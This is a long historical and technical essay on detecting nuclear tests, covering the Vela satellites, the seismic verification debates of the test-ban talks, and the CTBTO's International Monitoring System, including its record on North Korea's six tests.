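The fourth pair, launched in April 1967, could also detect explosions in the atmosphere. The earlier satellites had spun to stay steady, but the new ones used motor-driven wheels, so their instruments could point at the Earth all the time. They carried sensors for the radio pulse from an explosion and an optical sensor called a bhangmeter, which American scientists had developed during their atmospheric tests.

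A bhangmeter measures how the brightness of a flash changes over fractions of a millisecond. *Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979) gives the timings for a 19-kiloton test in Nevada in 1952. The light first peaked after about 0.3 milliseconds, fell to a minimum at 12 milliseconds, and peaked again at about 130. The second peak lasted about 100 times as long as the first and contained about 99 percent of the light energy.

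The dip comes from the shock wave. The bomb heats the air around it to about a million degrees, and a shell of compressed air expands outward, glowing but opaque. At first the flash brightens because the shell is growing. Then the shell cools as it takes in cold air, and the flash dims, although the air inside is still much hotter. By the minimum, the shell has cooled enough to start becoming transparent. The Nevada fireball was 200 meters across at that point. Light from the hot interior then escapes, and the flash brightens again until the interior cools too.

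By then the fireball has taken in so much air that the design of the bomb hardly matters. The shape of the curve is nearly the same for every explosion below an altitude of about 30 kilometers. Only the timing depends on the yield, so analysts can estimate the yield from the time of the minimum.

Some other light sources, natural or man-made, can match either the duration of the flash or its power, but Barasch knew of none that matched both. He calculated that even a rare lightning "super bolt" would need 400 times its observed energy and would have to last 100 times as long to imitate a one-kiloton bomb. He concluded that the signature was unmistakable. That seems right for natural light on Earth, but his argument doesn't cover a fault in the sensor or a glint from something close to the satellite.

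### Twelve satellites and their successors

The first pair of Vela satellites launched from Cape Canaveral on October 17, 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, had entered into force on October 10. The satellites were officially an experiment to find out whether detection from orbit was feasible, so the United States had ratified the treaty with four years of research but no working network in space.

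That research seems to have mattered a good deal. Doyle Evans, a physicist who worked on Vela throughout, recalled that President Kennedy had "a lot of trouble" getting agreement on the treaty until he had assurances about monitoring. Conner (1977), in *Detection of Nuclear Explosions from Satellites and Space Physics Research*, notes that effective surveillance of foreign nuclear activities was one of four safeguards the United States set as conditions for ratification. Grant goes further and claims that the treaty wouldn't have happened without Vela. But that claim appeared in a Los Alamos magazine, which had an interest in crediting the lab, and the Cuban missile crisis a year earlier had also given both sides a strong reason to want a treaty. The Senate approved it on September 24, before any Vela satellite had flown, so if Vela reassured the senators, they were relying on plans for the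 satellites.

Five more launches by April 1970 brought the total to twelve satellites. The Air Force had expected the first six to last six months each, but they ran for five years, and it cancelled two launches it no longer needed. The later six were built to last 18 months, and one worked for 15 years. Operators switched off the last satellite on September 27, 1984, while it was still functioning.

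By then other satellites carried nuclear detectors. The Air Force began putting them on its missile-warning satellites in the 1970s and on Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites in April 1980, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Cosmic custodians* (2022). Sharing a satellite saves the cost of a separate launch. About 30 GPS satellites each circle the Earth twice a day. Computers on the ground examine the data around the clock, and operators report a suspected explosion to the national command authorities, including the White House.

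The last set of detectors in the current GPS series launched on May 30, 2025. The next series should start launching in 2027, after 12 years of design and testing, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Space-based nuclear detonation detection mission endures*. The new series includes a camera that takes tens of thousands of frames a second, which should help separate real signals from false ones. The NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, delivered the fifth set of the new series in July 2026 (NNSA, 2026).

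Such a network takes continuing work to maintain. Each detector in a separate family, for detecting explosions at high altitude and in space, takes about four and a half years to build. In 2022 Los Alamos was working on the fourth, the last it could make. Manufacturers had stopped making many of the parts, so it had to begin a new design.

### From space tests to air tests

The program was meant to detect tests in space but mostly recorded tests in the atmosphere. The original plan was to launch more satellites of the first design, but the designers kept adding to them. France and China had not signed the treaty and kept testing in the air, so the sensors added in 1967 had explosions to detect.

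They also filled a gap in the older network, which faced the Soviet Union. Fisk's panel had warned that this network might miss atmospheric explosions of a few hundred kilotons or more in remote areas. By 1977, according to Conner, the satellites had detected "many foreign nuclear explosions in the atmosphere." *VELA* (1993), a retrospective in the journal *Acta Astronautica*, reports that they had collected data from about 40 events by 1984.

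### Gamma-ray bursts

Ray Klebesadel, who took charge of the X-ray and gamma-ray instruments at Los Alamos in 1965, kept a file of events that had triggered the detectors but were clearly not bombs. In 1969 he and Roy Olson went back over data from the fourth pair of satellites and found an odd burst of gamma rays from July 2, 1967, which had triggered both those satellites and the older third pair. It looked natural, but the clocks on board weren't precise enough to locate its source.

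The fifth and sixth pairs had better timing. Gamma rays travel at the speed of light and take up to 0.8 seconds to cross the orbit, so they usually reach one satellite slightly before another. The delay gives the direction:

cos θ = cΔt / d

Here Δt is the delay, c is the speed of light, d is the distance between the two satellites, and θ is the angle between the source and the line joining them. For two satellites on opposite sides of the orbit, a delay of 0.4 seconds gives a θ of about 60 degrees, so the source lies somewhere on a circle in the sky. A third satellite narrows the circle to two points.

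*Observations of Gamma-Ray Bursts of Cosmic Origin* (Klebesadel, Strong and Olson, 1973) reported 16 bursts detected between July 1969 and July 1972, lasting from under a tenth of a second to about 30 seconds. Their directions ruled out the Earth and the Sun as sources. Each burst was also about equally strong at every satellite that recorded it, which meant the sources were at least several million kilometers away. Astronomers now know that the sources are in distant galaxies.

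The discovery depended on how the team handled false alerts. The fifth pair of satellites triggered often, so the engineers accepted some loss of sensitivity in the sixth, which triggered only 47 times in two years. Of those triggers, 22 were responses to the cosmic bursts. The team could find the bursts because the network kept records of events that weren't bombs. They counted a burst only if at least two satellites had recorded it within four seconds of each other.

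Klebesadel denied the common story, repeated in Guinness World Records' *First detection of cosmic gamma ray bursts*, that the discovery remained classified until 1973. In his account with Bonnell, neither the data nor the discovery was ever secret, and the team delayed announcing it mainly because they wanted to confirm the result.

### Whether Vela deterred anyone

The Vela satellites found no test in space. According to the *Vela* entry, they never detected an illegal test in the atmosphere either, though experts still dispute a double flash that one of them recorded on September 22, 1979. Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* describes the flash as apparently characteristic of a nuclear explosion.

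The satellites were useful in the treaty debate and detected French and Chinese tests. It is harder to tell whether they deterred anybody from testing in space. The people who built them think they did. In December 1965 the Vela scientists published details of the instruments and data from the first six satellites in an engineering journal. Ian Strong, one of the Los Alamos physicists, reasoned that Soviet scientists would read the papers and see that the detectors worked. "The Russians never did cheat," he told Grant. This is weak evidence, since the Soviets may have had no use for a test in space anyway.

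The Soviets probably had little use for a secret test in space after 1963, because the treaty left underground tests legal. Fisk's panel had estimated that testing in space would cost three to ten times as much as ordinary testing, take about twice as long, and produce poorer measurements. The main exception was research on how high-altitude explosions disrupt radar and radio, which mattered for missile defense and was hard to do underground. The panel thought the Soviets could carry out some such experiments in secret "until a high altitude control system is established, but probably not afterwards." If the satellites prevented any tests, those tests were probably of this kind.

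The moratorium from late 1958 to 1961 offers a rough comparison, because no Vela satellite was in orbit. The panel found that intelligence did not support the idea that the Soviets had cheated, which suggests they held back without any satellites to deter them. But the network couldn't detect explosions in space at the time, so the comparison depends mostly on the intelligence agencies' ability to notice rocket launches.

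A network also deters only those who know about it, and in 1949 the Soviets didn't know that the Americans could detect their bomb. How much they should know is less clear. Strong wanted them to see how well the instruments worked, whereas Fisk expected planners who were unsure what American intelligence could detect to overestimate it. Soviet records could show whether proven capability or uncertainty mattered, if either did. The most useful record would be a rejected proposal for a secret test in space, with officials' reasons for rejecting it. Neither Grant nor Sandia Lab News cites one.

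## Seismic networks for underground nuclear tests

The treaty that took effect a week before the first Vela launch left underground tests legal. American, Soviet and British leaders had apparently all favored banning those too, but the United States would not sign a ban it could not verify. If a bomb is buried deep enough to trap the debris, distant sensors can detect only its seismic waves, and in the late 1950s nobody could reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

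Before 1960, seismology was a small academic field. It received about $0.7 million a year in national support in the United States, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Most stations recorded on paper that few outsiders saw, and no single instrument could record both strong and weak signals.

### One explosion to go on

When experts from eight countries met in Geneva on July 1, 1958, the only fully contained underground nuclear explosion so far was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada in September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismometers had detected it no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometers because of a recording in Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that this recording shows numerous signals of about the same size within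 24 hours. Around ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's, so an analyst who didn't know when to look could hardly have picked it out.

The two governments disagreed about the purpose of the meeting, known as the Conference of Experts. Eisenhower wanted scientists to establish whether monitoring was feasible before anyone negotiated a ban. Khrushchev considered a ban a political decision, and the Soviets saw the technical talks as a formality before a ban.

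The experts had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first wave to arrive, the P-wave, should move the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The experts decided that at least five well-placed stations would need to record a signal strong enough to show this first motion.

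The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. Yevgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the air. He expected ordinary earthquake stations to help with underground tests. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, Scoville replied that five of the Soviet posts would never get a clear first motion from a one-kiloton explosion. The Western experts also didn't trust stations run by the country being monitored, because switching a few wires could make an upward motion appear as a downward one on the record.

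The American physicists Richard Latter and Harold Brown calculated that a network would need about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. Fedorov said the Soviet Union would not accept that. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. This network would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small share of those around one kiloton. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the larger events that remained unidentified, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

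The conference agreed on Penney's design in August. The design would have put 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with a staff of at least 30, which Scoville considered a major concession. He believed afterward that the Soviets had no plans to cheat, partly because they had pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton. He also warned that without inspections the network could never prove that a deep explosion had occurred, because the country responsible could always call it an earthquake.

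Nobody ever built the network.

### The same data, two answers

In October 1958 the United States carried out another series of tests in Nevada, Hardtack II. Five of the underground explosions produced significant seismic waves, but only two, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, gave enough data to judge Penney's design. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that the design would identify 90 percent of events only above 20 kilotons, four times the yield the experts had agreed on. First motions had turned out to be harder to read through background noise than expected, and more earthquakes seemed to match an explosion of any given size.

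The Soviets refused for months to discuss the new data. When their seismologists finally met the Americans in November and December 1959, much of the argument was about how large a seismic signal a bomb of a given yield produces. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one whole unit means ground motion ten times as large. According to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the two sides fitted different lines to the same handful of explosions, with M as the magnitude and Y as the yield in kilotons:

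American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The table compares these with two formulas that seismologists published decades later, after hundreds more tests.

| Yield | American fit, 1959 | Soviet fit, 1959 | Nevada, 1981 formula | Soviet site in Kazakhstan, 1992 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

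The American and Soviet formulas of 1959 give nearly the same magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion and agree at about 45 kilotons, so the two sides had little to argue about for large tests. At one kiloton the formulas differ by 0.55 magnitude units. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit down the scale, so this gap changes the number of comparable earthquakes by a factor of about 3.5. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000. The Soviets said 7,400, and the difference between the formulas roughly accounts for the gap between those two figures. The Soviets then lowered their figure to 3,000, which the formulas alone can't explain.

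The lines differed mainly because the two sides chose different data. A layer in the upper mantle spreads seismic waves out, so they are weak between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometers from their source, a region seismologists call the shadow zone. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out the readings from this zone, the smaller explosions, and two California stations whose readings were unusually low. Carl Romney, a seismologist who worked for the American military, insisted on using all the data. Both choices are defensible. Readings from the shadow zone make an explosion look smaller than it was, but dropping inconvenient points after seeing them makes it easy to get the answer one wants. The American statistician John Tukey told Riznichenko that almost any other statistician would look at him "in a very peculiar way".

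For Nevada, the later formula falls between the two at low yields. But even the Soviet line was too low for the Soviet test site, which the Americans needed to monitor. The mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, while the colder rock under Kazakhstan transmits them well. The Soviets had not yet tested a bomb underground, so nobody had direct evidence of this in 1959. A hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton bomb in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, would not accept the report because the Soviets "have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales think the report was about right.

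Romney's forecasts to Congress were further off. In 1959 he testified that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number in those two countries was about zero. He had overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated networks' ability to detect small events, and assumed that bombs produce weaker signals than they do, all of which made monitoring look harder than it was.

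The delegations disagreed even about the seismometers. The Americans had used a standard model invented by Hugo Benioff, and the Soviets rejected the data because the instrument did not exactly match the 1958 specifications. The Americans answered that no existing instrument did. Barth read the verbatim records and found that every scientist sided with his own country in these disputes, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. He found no sign that the Soviets were arguing in bad faith or that the American scientists had orders to disagree. The data were sparse enough for each side to interpret them to suit its government.

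The Americans also brought a new theory by Albert Latter, who had calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large enough cavity could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb. Latter opposed a test ban, but Hans Bethe, who presented the theory with him in Geneva, was one of the ban's best-known supporters. The Soviets "seemed stunned", Bethe recalled, since the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a huge scale. One Soviet scientist argued that a cavity would make no real difference, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. An American panel had already estimated that a tenfold reduction was more realistic. The theory still weakened the case for a ban, because opponents could now say that any network would miss a sufficiently determined cheat. The Americans found the method hard to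 carry out themselves. They planned a cavity for a 100-ton test explosion at a cost of $3.2 million, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig it.

### What the Americans built

The dispute was very good for seismology. In March 1959 a government panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on the field and putting modern instruments in 100 to 200 existing stations. Congress provided the money, and Barth estimates that research funding rose more than 30-fold. The program was called Vela Uniform, and it was the seismic part of the effort that also produced the satellites. *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from about two years into the negotiations, describes the program's goal as a marked improvement within two to three years, or by around 1963.

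The most useful product of Vela Uniform, the US research program on detecting underground tests, was probably the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey began installing in the early 1960s. It grew to about 125 stations in more than 60 countries. All of them used the same instruments, so seismologists could for the first time directly compare the size of a wave in different countries. The stations recorded continuously, and most of what they recorded was earthquakes. Those records helped establish the theory of plate tectonics, which gave scientists with no interest in nuclear tests a reason to value the network.

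The new stations soon produced results. Six of them, and one in Sweden, detected the Soviet Union's first underground bomb on October 11, 1961. The explosion had a magnitude of about 4.8, and someone apparently identified it as nuclear, but few people heard about it. When the Atomic Energy Commission announced another Soviet underground test the following February, on the day it happened, it was widely thought to be the first. Supporters of a test ban praised the rapid detection without knowing that the network had already detected an earlier test.

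In December 1961 the Americans exploded a three-kiloton bomb, Gnome, in a salt formation in New Mexico. They had expected salt to weaken the signal, but it was stronger than the one from the five-kiloton Logan test. That was good news for detection, but when seismologists used the recordings to locate the explosion, they placed it outside the area that inspectors could have searched under a Soviet proposal of the time, and at a depth of about 130 kilometers instead of 350 meters. No one can drill that deep, so analysts following the rules would have classified Gnome as an earthquake. Corrections for local differences in the Earth's crust can fix such errors, but calculating them requires events whose true locations are already known.

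### Many sensors working as one

The Americans also invested in arrays. An array is a group of seismometers spread over an area, with all the recordings sent to one place to be analyzed together. A seismic wave from far away reaches the seismometers in a predictable order, so a computer can shift each recording by the right delay and add them up. The signal lines up across the recordings, while the noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, partly cancels.

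Suppose each of N sensors records a signal of size s and random noise of typical size σ. After the computer adds up the recordings, the signal is N times as large. The noise grows only by the square root of N, because independent random errors add as squares (N sensors give a total variance of Nσ², whose square root is σ√N). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

Ns / (σ√N) = √N × (s / σ)

An array of 25 sensors improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 5. Since log 5 is about 0.7, the array can detect events 0.7 magnitude units smaller than a single sensor can. By the later formula for the Soviet test site, an explosion that much smaller has about an eighth of the yield. Detecting events another 0.7 units smaller would take 625 sensors.

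Rost and Thomas note in *Array Seismology* (2002) that the formula assumes identical signals at every sensor and completely unrelated noise. The largest array of the period, which the United States built in eastern Montana in 1965, met neither assumption. It had 525 short-period seismometers in 21 clusters across 200 kilometers, which by the formula should have improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 23. But the signal changed shape as it crossed such a large area, so the recordings no longer matched. Within each cluster, the sensors were so close together that they picked up the same noise, so the operators removed about nine of the 25 to leave the rest two to three kilometers apart.

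Green's *A Large Aperture Seismic Array* (1965) describes the Montana project as an experiment meant mainly to give a clearer view of events that seismologists could already detect. Green's solution to the volume of data was to have a computer monitor a few outputs from widely separated parts of the array, estimate where each event had happened, and save all 525 recordings only if the location was of interest, such as the Soviet Union or China. He expected no more than ten such events a day. Lincoln Laboratory's *Seismic Discrimination* (1966) reports that most of the equipment was more reliable than the engineers had expected.

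Planners hoped that a few giant arrays could monitor the whole world. Norway agreed in 1968 to host one about 110 kilometers across, because the country's geology is good for recording events in the Soviet Union. The United States paid for it, and the Norwegian parliament approved it without debate. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, recall that even a left-wing party normally wary of cooperating with Washington supported it. Britain had its own program of medium-sized arrays, at home and in Canada, India and Australia.

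After some years it became clear that a few giant arrays could not monitor underground tests adequately. Analysts also found that an array's few best clusters of seismometers often performed as well as the whole array. In 1976 the American funders told Norway that they would pay for only a smaller version of its array, and in 1978 contractors dismantled the one in Montana. The Norwegians and Americans then designed a much smaller type, a few kilometers across, to record events up to about 3,000 kilometers away. The first opened in 1985, and other countries copied it. NORSAR, the Norwegian institution that grew out of the original project, runs one in the far north with 25 seismometers within three kilometers. It is now part of the test ban treaty's monitoring network.

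### Telling explosions from earthquakes

At first, better detection did little to help analysts tell explosions from earthquakes. The whole 1958 design depended on the first-motion method, which turned out to be very unreliable. On most records of small events, the P-wave grows gradually out of the noise, so an analyst can't tell whether the ground first moved up or down.

Seismologists found a better method by measuring surface waves as well as P-waves. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and vibrate much more slowly than P-waves, about once every 20 seconds. Explosions are compact and very brief, and they produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do. In June 1963 James Brune and his colleagues at Columbia University compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. When the short-period waves were of equal size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10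 times larger than the largest from any explosion.

Analysts turned this into a routine test. They measure one magnitude from the P-wave (mb) and another from the surface waves (Ms), and check whether Ms is unusually low for that mb. An 80-kiloton American test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965 had an Ms of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Two seismologists then used the method to correctly identify two events in southern Algeria as French nuclear tests. In a comparison of Nevada earthquakes and explosions completed in 1971, the two groups were separated by an average of 0.8 magnitude units and showed no sign of merging at low magnitudes, even below mb 4.

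Of all events with an mb of 4.5 or more, analysts could classify 90 percent as earthquakes simply because they were more than 30 kilometers deep or more than 25 kilometers out to sea. They could identify the remaining 10 percent by comparing Ms with mb. From this, Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963. They made this judgment in hindsight, and they concede that the standard network would have needed more stations to cover Eurasia well. They also estimate that Penney's network, which was never built, would have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, ten times smaller than the Americans were asking for.

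### The price of being late

Brune's paper appeared less than two months before American, British and Soviet ministers signed the treaty that left out underground tests. Ringdal and colleagues state flatly that the treaty excluded them because the science for verifying a ban on them did not yet exist, and there are good reasons to agree.

In early 1960 the two sides came close to an agreement. The United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted the threshold, provided that everyone also refrained temporarily from smaller tests. They still disagreed, mainly about inspections. The Americans wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets later offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to eight to ten and Khrushchev was offering two or three. Inspections were for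 events that seismologists couldn't identify, so a method that identified nearly all such events would have removed most of the reason for the disagreement.

But the American position does not seem to have rested on science alone. The figure of 20 inspections came from a rule of inspecting about 30 percent of unidentified events. In 1962 new data cut the expected number of unidentified Soviet events above the threshold to between 10 and 15 a year. The same rule would have given three to five inspections, very close to the Soviet offer. The Americans could reply that they had since dropped the threshold and were proposing to ban all underground tests, so inspectors would have to check smaller events too. That is a fair point, but it means that better seismology would have moved the argument to smaller bombs and might not have ended it. A Pentagon panel judged in 1962 that even a network able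 to detect 1.5 to 3 kilotons in typical Nevada rock would let the Soviets study most of the important principles of weapon design in secret.

Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Richards and Zavales doubt that he could have won them for a full ban even if the two governments had agreed on inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty on condition that the United States keep up an extensive program of underground testing, which a full ban would have prohibited. The Americans made a last attempt at a full ban in Moscow in July 1963. Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, asked to meet his Soviet counterparts, but his hosts told him they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable.

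The later tests are even harder to blame on the sensors. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the talks failed, about one a week. The count starts in the early 1960s, several years before seismologists had the monitoring capability, but governments kept testing after that capability existed, so late monitoring can't explain all of the tests. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, count about 220 American and 278 Soviet underground explosions in the 14 years from 1976.

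In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials had also considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons, and seismologists could easily have monitored any of the three. The Secretary of Defense insisted on 150, most likely because it interfered least with the weapons program. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. The accusation depended on how analysts accounted for differences in rock between test sites, since using a Nevada formula for another site can overestimate a bomb's yield severalfold. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but no more than random measurement error would produce. The treaty provided for an exchange of test data that would have helped to settle the dispute, but the United States put off ratification and the exchange did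 not happen until 1988.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to a test ban was that several American administrations wanted to continue testing and used doubts about verification as cover. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and their article argues for a full ban. Still, their explanation fits the 1970s and 1980s better than the technical one. The technical explanation is stronger for 1963, when the doubts were honest and the data were poor. The agreement that poor data most likely prevented then was a ban on tests above magnitude 4.75, which both governments had accepted in principle. That magnitude turned out to correspond to only 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet test site, so the ban would have stopped most of the tests the Soviets wanted to conduct there.

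Seismologists could not have learned everything they needed before 1958, because some of it required records of explosions, and Brune's comparison used 35 of them. But they could study the background of natural earthquakes without any bombs. Until 1962, American estimates of how many shallow earthquakes strike the Soviet Union each year relied on records from two years, 1932 and 1936. When researchers used newer and better records, the estimate for magnitude 4 and above fell from 600 to 170.

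## The International Monitoring System of the nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the full test ban that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on, opened for signature on September 24, 1996. It prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Thirty years later it has not taken effect, but the network designed to detect violations has been running for most of that time and has detected all six nuclear tests that any country has announced this century.

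### Getting ready for a treaty that never took effect

Seismologists began testing a monitoring network more than a decade before the treaty was finished. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries, to work out how governments could share seismic data. In the group's first trial, in 1984, national centers exchanged simple measurements such as arrival times. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recordings themselves. The third began in January 1995 and ran continuously, with a data center in Virginia, while negotiators were writing the treaty. The negotiators of 1996 therefore had a working network to copy, unlike the experts of 1958, who had argued from a single explosion.

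The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect, so the countries that had signed set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build it in advance. The commission's staff started work in Vienna the following March. Most people call the commission the CTBTO, after the permanent organization it is supposed to become. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists its two main tasks as preparing the monitoring system and persuading more countries to ratify. It will do both until the treaty takes effect, and this interim body has already operated a global network for almost three decades.

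Getting countries to ratify the treaty has gone less well than building the stations. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that these are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor at the time. Every country that might plausibly build a bomb therefore has a veto, and nine ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify a ban in China and Russia, according to Rombach's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026).

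The treaty still has some force in the meantime. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed an agreement must not undermine its purpose, and Rombach thinks this binds China, Russia and the United States. Thomas DiNanno, an American official, disagrees, arguing in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO* that the Bush administration publicly gave up any such obligation. Whoever is right, nobody can demand an on-site inspection until all nine have ratified.

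### What the stations record

The complete system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table uses the CTBTO's figures for the stations. "Data received" is the average data availability of the certified stations in 2024.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | Data received | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% | Waves in rock, sent to Vienna continuously |
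| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% | Waves in rock, used to refine an event's location and size |
| Underwater sound | 11 | 11 | 85% | Explosions in or near the sea |
| Low-frequency air sound | 60 | 54 | 98% | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 96% for particles, 87% for gases | Radioactive debris |

Eleven stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels far in water. Half of the 80 radionuclide stations are also due to have sensors for radioactive gases, and 26 of those 40 sensors had been certified by the end of 2025. The laboratories re-examine samples from the stations.

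In February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified. Since then, a repair to an underwater cable at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean has given the network full underwater coverage for the first time, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. On October 5 the CTBTO certified the last station the United States had promised, an array in Antarctica that detects low-frequency sound, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. At the end of 2025, work had not started on 13 other stations.

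### From arrival times to xenon

If a country explodes a bomb deep underground, the first sign is a slight increase in ground motion at the nearest seismic stations. Software divides the average motion over a short recent window by the average over a longer one and records a detection when the ratio exceeds a threshold (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

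Computers in Vienna then look for a single place and time that would account for the detections at several stations. For each station i,

tᵢ = t₀ + Tᵢ(x, y, z)

Here tᵢ is the moment the wave arrived at station i, t₀ is the moment of the explosion, and Tᵢ is the travel time to that station from a point with coordinates x and y at depth z. The three coordinates and the time of the explosion are unknown, so the calculation needs at least four measurements. Arrays help because they also show which direction a wave came from. The software adjusts its estimate until the predicted arrivals match the recorded ones to within two seconds. A wave in the upper mantle covers about 16 kilometers in that time, which roughly indicates how far off a location can be when only a few stations contribute.

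Human analysts check the computers' list of events. About 60 percent of the events in the analysts' final bulletin come from that list, and they find the rest by other means. In 2025 government experts approved a new program called NET-VISA, which uses Bayesian statistics and machine learning to give analysts a better starting list.

The location of a suspected nuclear test matters because the treaty limits an inspection to an area of 1,000 square kilometers, with no two points more than 50 kilometers apart. If the location is too imprecise, inspectors could search the wrong area.

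Analysts can often tell that an event was an explosion by comparing its surface waves with its P-waves. They can't tell from the waves whether it was nuclear, because enough TNT in the same hole would shake the ground in much the same way. Proof of a nuclear origin has to come from fission products. Most of these stay trapped in rock melted by the explosion, but radioactive xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks over days or weeks. Neither earthquakes nor chemical explosives produce radioactive xenon.

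Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon all the time. To tell a test from this background, specialists compare the proportions of several forms of xenon, much as Tracerlab's chemists compared fission products in 1949, and use wind records to work out where the gas could have come from. The CTBTO has had a project to measure the background since 2008, and in 2025 it had three transportable detectors running in Japan. Xenon-133 also decays quickly, with a half-life of about 5.2 days. When a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after North Korea's 2013 test, only about one part in 1,500 of the original xenon-133 was left.

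The CTBTO sends its data and analyses to the countries that have signed the treaty, and those countries, not the CTBTO, decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

### North Korea's six tests

India and Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in May 1998, about a year after the CTBTO's staff started work. North Korea has carried out all the declared tests since then. The yields in the table are rough outside estimates, and for some tests experts' figures differ by a factor of two or more.

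| Test | Seismic magnitude | Estimated yield | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1 kiloton | Found in Canada about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 2 to 5 kilotons | None found |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | About 10 kilotons | Found in Japan after 55 days |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | About 10 kilotons | No conclusive finding |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 15 to 25 kilotons | None found |
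| September 2017 | 6.1 | 100 to 250 kilotons | Traces found by South Korea, not conclusive |

North Korea conducted its first nuclear test before the network was finished. Seven months later, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a group that supports the treaty, told The Washington Times (2007) that 240 stations existed and another 80 had to be built. Even so, 22 seismic stations recorded the explosion, which was smaller than the system's designers had planned for. A station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, some 7,000 kilometers away, detected xenon from the test. Sixty-one seismic stations recorded the second test, in 2009, and 94 recorded the third.

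The seismic record is therefore very good, but the xenon record is much weaker. The 2009 bomb was several times as powerful as the first, yet nobody found any xenon from it, presumably because the rock sealed well. The lack of xenon hardly mattered, because North Korea announced every test, and faking the 2017 explosion would have taken an implausible 100,000 tonnes of buried TNT. Xenon would matter most for a small test that a government denied, but a small explosion produces less of it.

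North Korea was also a fairly easy case, because it tested at one known site and wanted the world to notice. Its tests show how well the network detects explosions, but not how well it would detect one that a government was trying to hide.

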